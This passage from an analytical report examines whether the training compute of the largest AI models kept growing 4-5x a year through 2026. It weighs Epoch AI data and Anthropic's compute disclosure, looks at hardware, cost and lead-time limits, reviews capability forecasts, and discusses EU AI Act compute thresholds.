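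Grok 4 is a better test because it appeared after the 2024 analysis, and it lies almost exactly on the 4x line. However, the estimate of its training compute is uncertain. Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP dubious and cites other estimates nearer 10²⁶. Growth since GPT-4 would be 5.4x a year at the higher value and 2.0x at the lower.

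There is no comparable model to test for December 2026. An Epoch AI summary online in September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it may be out of date, because the largest data centre it lists has less than half the capacity of the largest on Epoch AI's November dashboard. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the largest run has grown only 2.4x a year since GPT-4. A run on the 4x line would now be about seven times larger than Grok 4's.

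### The evidence for late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. The estimate is based on the top five language models, whose compute grew about 10,000-fold. At 5x a year, that much growth takes about 5.7 years, roughly from the start of 2020 to late 2025. This suggests that the estimate reflects little or no growth from 2026, despite the recent update.

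An average since 2020 also changes slowly. Growth of 5x a year for five years and 2x in the sixth still averages 4.3x a year, inside the 90 percent range of 4x to 6x that Epoch AI gives for this trend. Selecting only the largest models adds a second problem, because if developers stop training bigger ones, few new models qualify and the fitted line hardly changes. The dashboard is therefore good evidence of fast growth since 2020 but poor evidence that it has continued over the past year.

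GPT-5 shows how this can happen. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Every earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

The reason is post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods allowed developers to cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result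 by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before. OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model soon, and applying the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments.

Epoch AI expected this effect to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, rising from 1 percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months. After that, better models would again need much more total compute, and GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's data analyst Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. At 4x a year from GPT-4, training runs would reach that size in January 2026. The comparison is inexact because his forecast leaves out post-training, but it suggests growth slower than 4x a year.

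The most capable models were also no longer always the largest. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing 5x a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth passed that level without clearly beating the best competing models. The trend in the largest runs can therefore continue even if most leading models use far less compute.

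### How the choice of models changes the rate

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, used Epoch AI's data on notable models to estimate how fast training compute requirements are rising. The yearly median grew about 48x from 2023 to 2024, then 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. Using the mean or the largest model for each year in their data gives very different rates.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 |
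|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48x | 1.35x |
| Mean | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| Largest | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.8x | 13x |
| Models with estimates | 65 | 48 | 37 | | |

A reader could use the same dataset to argue that compute rose sharply in 2024 or that it fell. Clancy and Naugle attribute the jump in the median to the arrival of large language models, and adopt 1.35x as their estimate of recent growth. The median probably also rose because small models dropped out of the sample, which raises it even if nobody trains anything larger. The smallest model of 2023 took 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, a tenth of AlexNet's compute, while the smallest of 2025 took about 10²².

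The criteria for notable models may add to this effect. Epoch AI now also includes models that cost more than $1 million to develop, which selects directly for high compute. The 1.35x figure describes the middle of this changing group over a single year, so it does not contradict growth of 4 to 5 times a year for the largest models. But it is a reason not to apply that rate to AI models in general.

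### Anthropic's disclosure and the effect of secrecy

The fall from 65 models to 37 is consistent with growing secrecy, though newer models have also had less time to qualify as notable. Major AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic made a partial exception on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he added that these included models that had advanced the capability frontier, and that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his clarification that the figure includes post-training.

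The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training compute and at most a thirty-fifth of what the trend from GPT-4 implies for December 2026. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used far less training compute than the trend in the largest runs would suggest.

Estimates run too high partly because analysts infer missing compute figures from how well models perform. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI inferred the compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores, and it included GPT-4.1 partly because that model outperformed GPT-4.5. When a company finds a better algorithm, its models score higher for the same compute, so this method overestimates their compute. Epoch AI marks the list's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as low-precision. In the wider database, the least certain estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

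Vladimir Nesov gave an example of such an error in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train its Opus 4 models, but after the disclosure he considered a value four times lower. He now guesses that Anthropic used half as much hardware as he had assumed, and a 16-bit number format, which typically runs at half the speed of the 8-bit format in his earlier guess.

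Errors of this kind could distort the growth rate as well as the level, because developers published more in 2020 than they do now. If the estimates were right for 2020 but three times too high for 2026, measured growth of 5x a year would actually be 4.2x. If they were ten times too high for 2026, it would be 3.4x, which is still rapid but below the range of 4 to 5x a year.

However, the disclosure does not refute a trend in the largest runs. It covers only one company, and McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks the statement is compatible with larger runs for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The disclosure also does not change the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on record.

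It also covers only released models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) charts the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased models in those charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Better algorithms and data also lower the loss, so the curves do not show how much compute these models took.

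Secrecy can bias the record in both directions, because outsiders may overestimate the compute used to train the models they know about and miss larger models that companies keep internal. Public evidence supports growth of about 4x a year in the compute of the largest training runs until mid-2025. That pace continued through 2026 only if someone has trained a model with several times the compute of Grok 4, and no company has disclosed doing so.

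## What drives the growth and what forecasts and laws build on it

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these contributed to the growth in training compute since 2018, using models that ranked among the ten largest when released.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% range | Share of growth |
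|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is calculated from the logarithm of its growth rate. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.6x a year. This is somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data for each factor cover different models. For models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have grown about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

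Faster hardware drove nearly all the growth in training compute before 2010, but only about a quarter of it since 2018. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, names investment in more chips as the main driver of recent growth.

Costs have therefore risen quickly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (95 percent range 2.0 to 3.1). GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, and at that rate the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, which would raise the 2027 figure to about $6 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion.

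The $40 million for GPT-4 covers energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. Buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million, so a developer needs far more capital than the cost of a run.

### How long the rate can last

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth to end. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but has to use older chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the value of a run of L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. When algorithms improve 3x a year and chips give 1.35x more computation per dollar each year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years.

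That matches the limit of 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2) in Epoch AI's analysis. Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029). The date is uncertain, partly because developers can add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting to start. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from runs of 100 days, citing GPT-4 and Grok 3, and assumes in its central case that they lengthen by only 13 percent a year. At that rate, run length would reach the limit in about eight years.

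If total compute grows 5x a year and training runs get 1.4x longer each year, the computing power behind each run must grow about 3.6x a year. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches nearly the same figure by comparing hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and a site at Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Computing power would therefore grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year.

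Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. For the trend in training compute to continue, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute would have to rise about 1.4x a year (3.6 divided by 2.5). Once runs stop getting longer, that share would have to double every year.

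That share is still small. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If that total tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, a training run using the whole data centre would occupy about 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute. The share would reach about 10 percent by the end of 2030 if it grew 1.4x a year, and 40 percent if it doubled every year.

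Earlier studies also found that growth could continue until 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest system will need about 2 million chips by then, or 1 to 27 percent of that year's production. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply could support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP (range 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰). If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, just under the central estimate.

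Companies may still be unable to build fast enough. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger investments take longer to produce results, and that investors will want to see the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
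| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. It estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until about 2035. The size of this delay is doubtful, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, which would add less than two years at a year each. Epoch AI says only that the delays accumulate, and elsewhere in the article it puts the increase at eight months per step,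 or perhaps four.

Spending has not slowed. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of capital is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

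The argument about lead times also applies to a company's total compute, and a company can devote more of that total to its largest run. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, so their share could rise. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years, until late 2026 or 2027.

Leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. In its example, two companies together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five.

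After that, the leaders' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep growing 4x a year, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Growth of 4-5x a year therefore looks physically possible for a few more years, but it depends increasingly on a few companies taking chips from other users.

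### Forecasts that extend the trend

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest models of 2030 could take about 3,000 times more compute than today's, which is five years of growth (5⁵ = 3,125). However, the same chapter's summary gives a 125-fold increase by 2030, which is only three years of growth at that rate (5³ = 125). Over five years, a 125-fold increase means 2.6x a year, close to the growth in chip sales.

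Small differences in the assumed growth rate matter just as much. The 2025 edition used 4x a year, which gives about 1,000-fold growth in five years, a third of what 5x gives. All these figures assume that the trend held through 2026, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Many forecasts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result, effective compute grows 13.5x a year. Some forecasters multiply by another 3 for improvements after pre-training, such as better prompting and software tools. The product is about 40x a year, which they state cautiously as more than 30x.

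The two added factors are much less certain than the first. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, and the 3x a year for improvements after pre-training is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Over five years, that 3x compounds to 243x. It may also involve some double counting, because some of these improvements now come from extra training compute. Developers need both larger runs and better algorithms, so a forecast can't assume that gains in one will fully replace gains in the other over many orders of magnitude.

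Slower compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect using time horizon, a measure of capability from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

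In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves as researchers run more experiments. If a company divides its research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, then:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Growth is measured in logarithms, so a fall from 4x to 2x a year halves the growth rate. If γ and r stay constant, that fall would make time horizon double every 14 months instead of every seven.

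Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each family includes models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95 percent after they corrected for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They do not consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains level off slightly for the largest models.

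They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish as results from the largest models suggest, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

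The result depends heavily on assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth still slowed time horizon growth by about 45 percent. But AI systems that do research could add labour much faster than hiring does. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance such systems could keep speeding up progress without more hardware. The long delays therefore apply only if a shortage of compute also holds back automated research.

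The model also includes all of a company's research compute, so a pause in the growth of the largest training runs would not by itself imply slower progress. The company could use the same chips for experiments instead.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Erben and colleagues argue for using compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and large amounts are expensive, so the rules fall mainly on rich companies. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

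More models exceed any fixed compute threshold every year. At 5x a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months, and smaller developers later reach the same scale. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold, with a median and a 90 percent range for the total released by the end of each year.

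| Training compute | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 (18 to 27) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1x a year, and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 percent typically went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest.

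Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within their ranges. They had used data from those years to build their forecasting model, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. As of late 2026, no known model exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP, a count at the bottom of their range. The forecasts also count models worldwide, including some that developers may never offer in the EU.

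Epoch AI used a different method on the same database and got similar results, projecting about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction, still gives 61 by 2030. Even if the largest runs stop growing, the count keeps rising as other developers exceed the threshold. It is therefore safer to predict that many more models will exceed a fixed threshold than to predict the size of the largest run.

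Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028. The number stays stable partly because they assume that the distribution of model sizes relative to the largest doesn't change. But one exceptional run could raise the threshold above nearly every other model, a problem similar to the one AlphaGo Zero caused for trend lines. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies now tend to keep secret.

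Better algorithms create the opposite problem by allowing models far below the EU's threshold to match those it was meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ by the end of 2026. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but many more models would then qualify, and keeping their number manageable would require raising it.

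Erben and colleagues favour the second aim. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. But according to Anthropic's disclosure, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below that threshold. Unless the EU counted operations that Anthropic left out, the higher threshold would miss some of the most advanced models, and the Commission would have to classify them on other grounds.

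The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to exceed the existing threshold within months.
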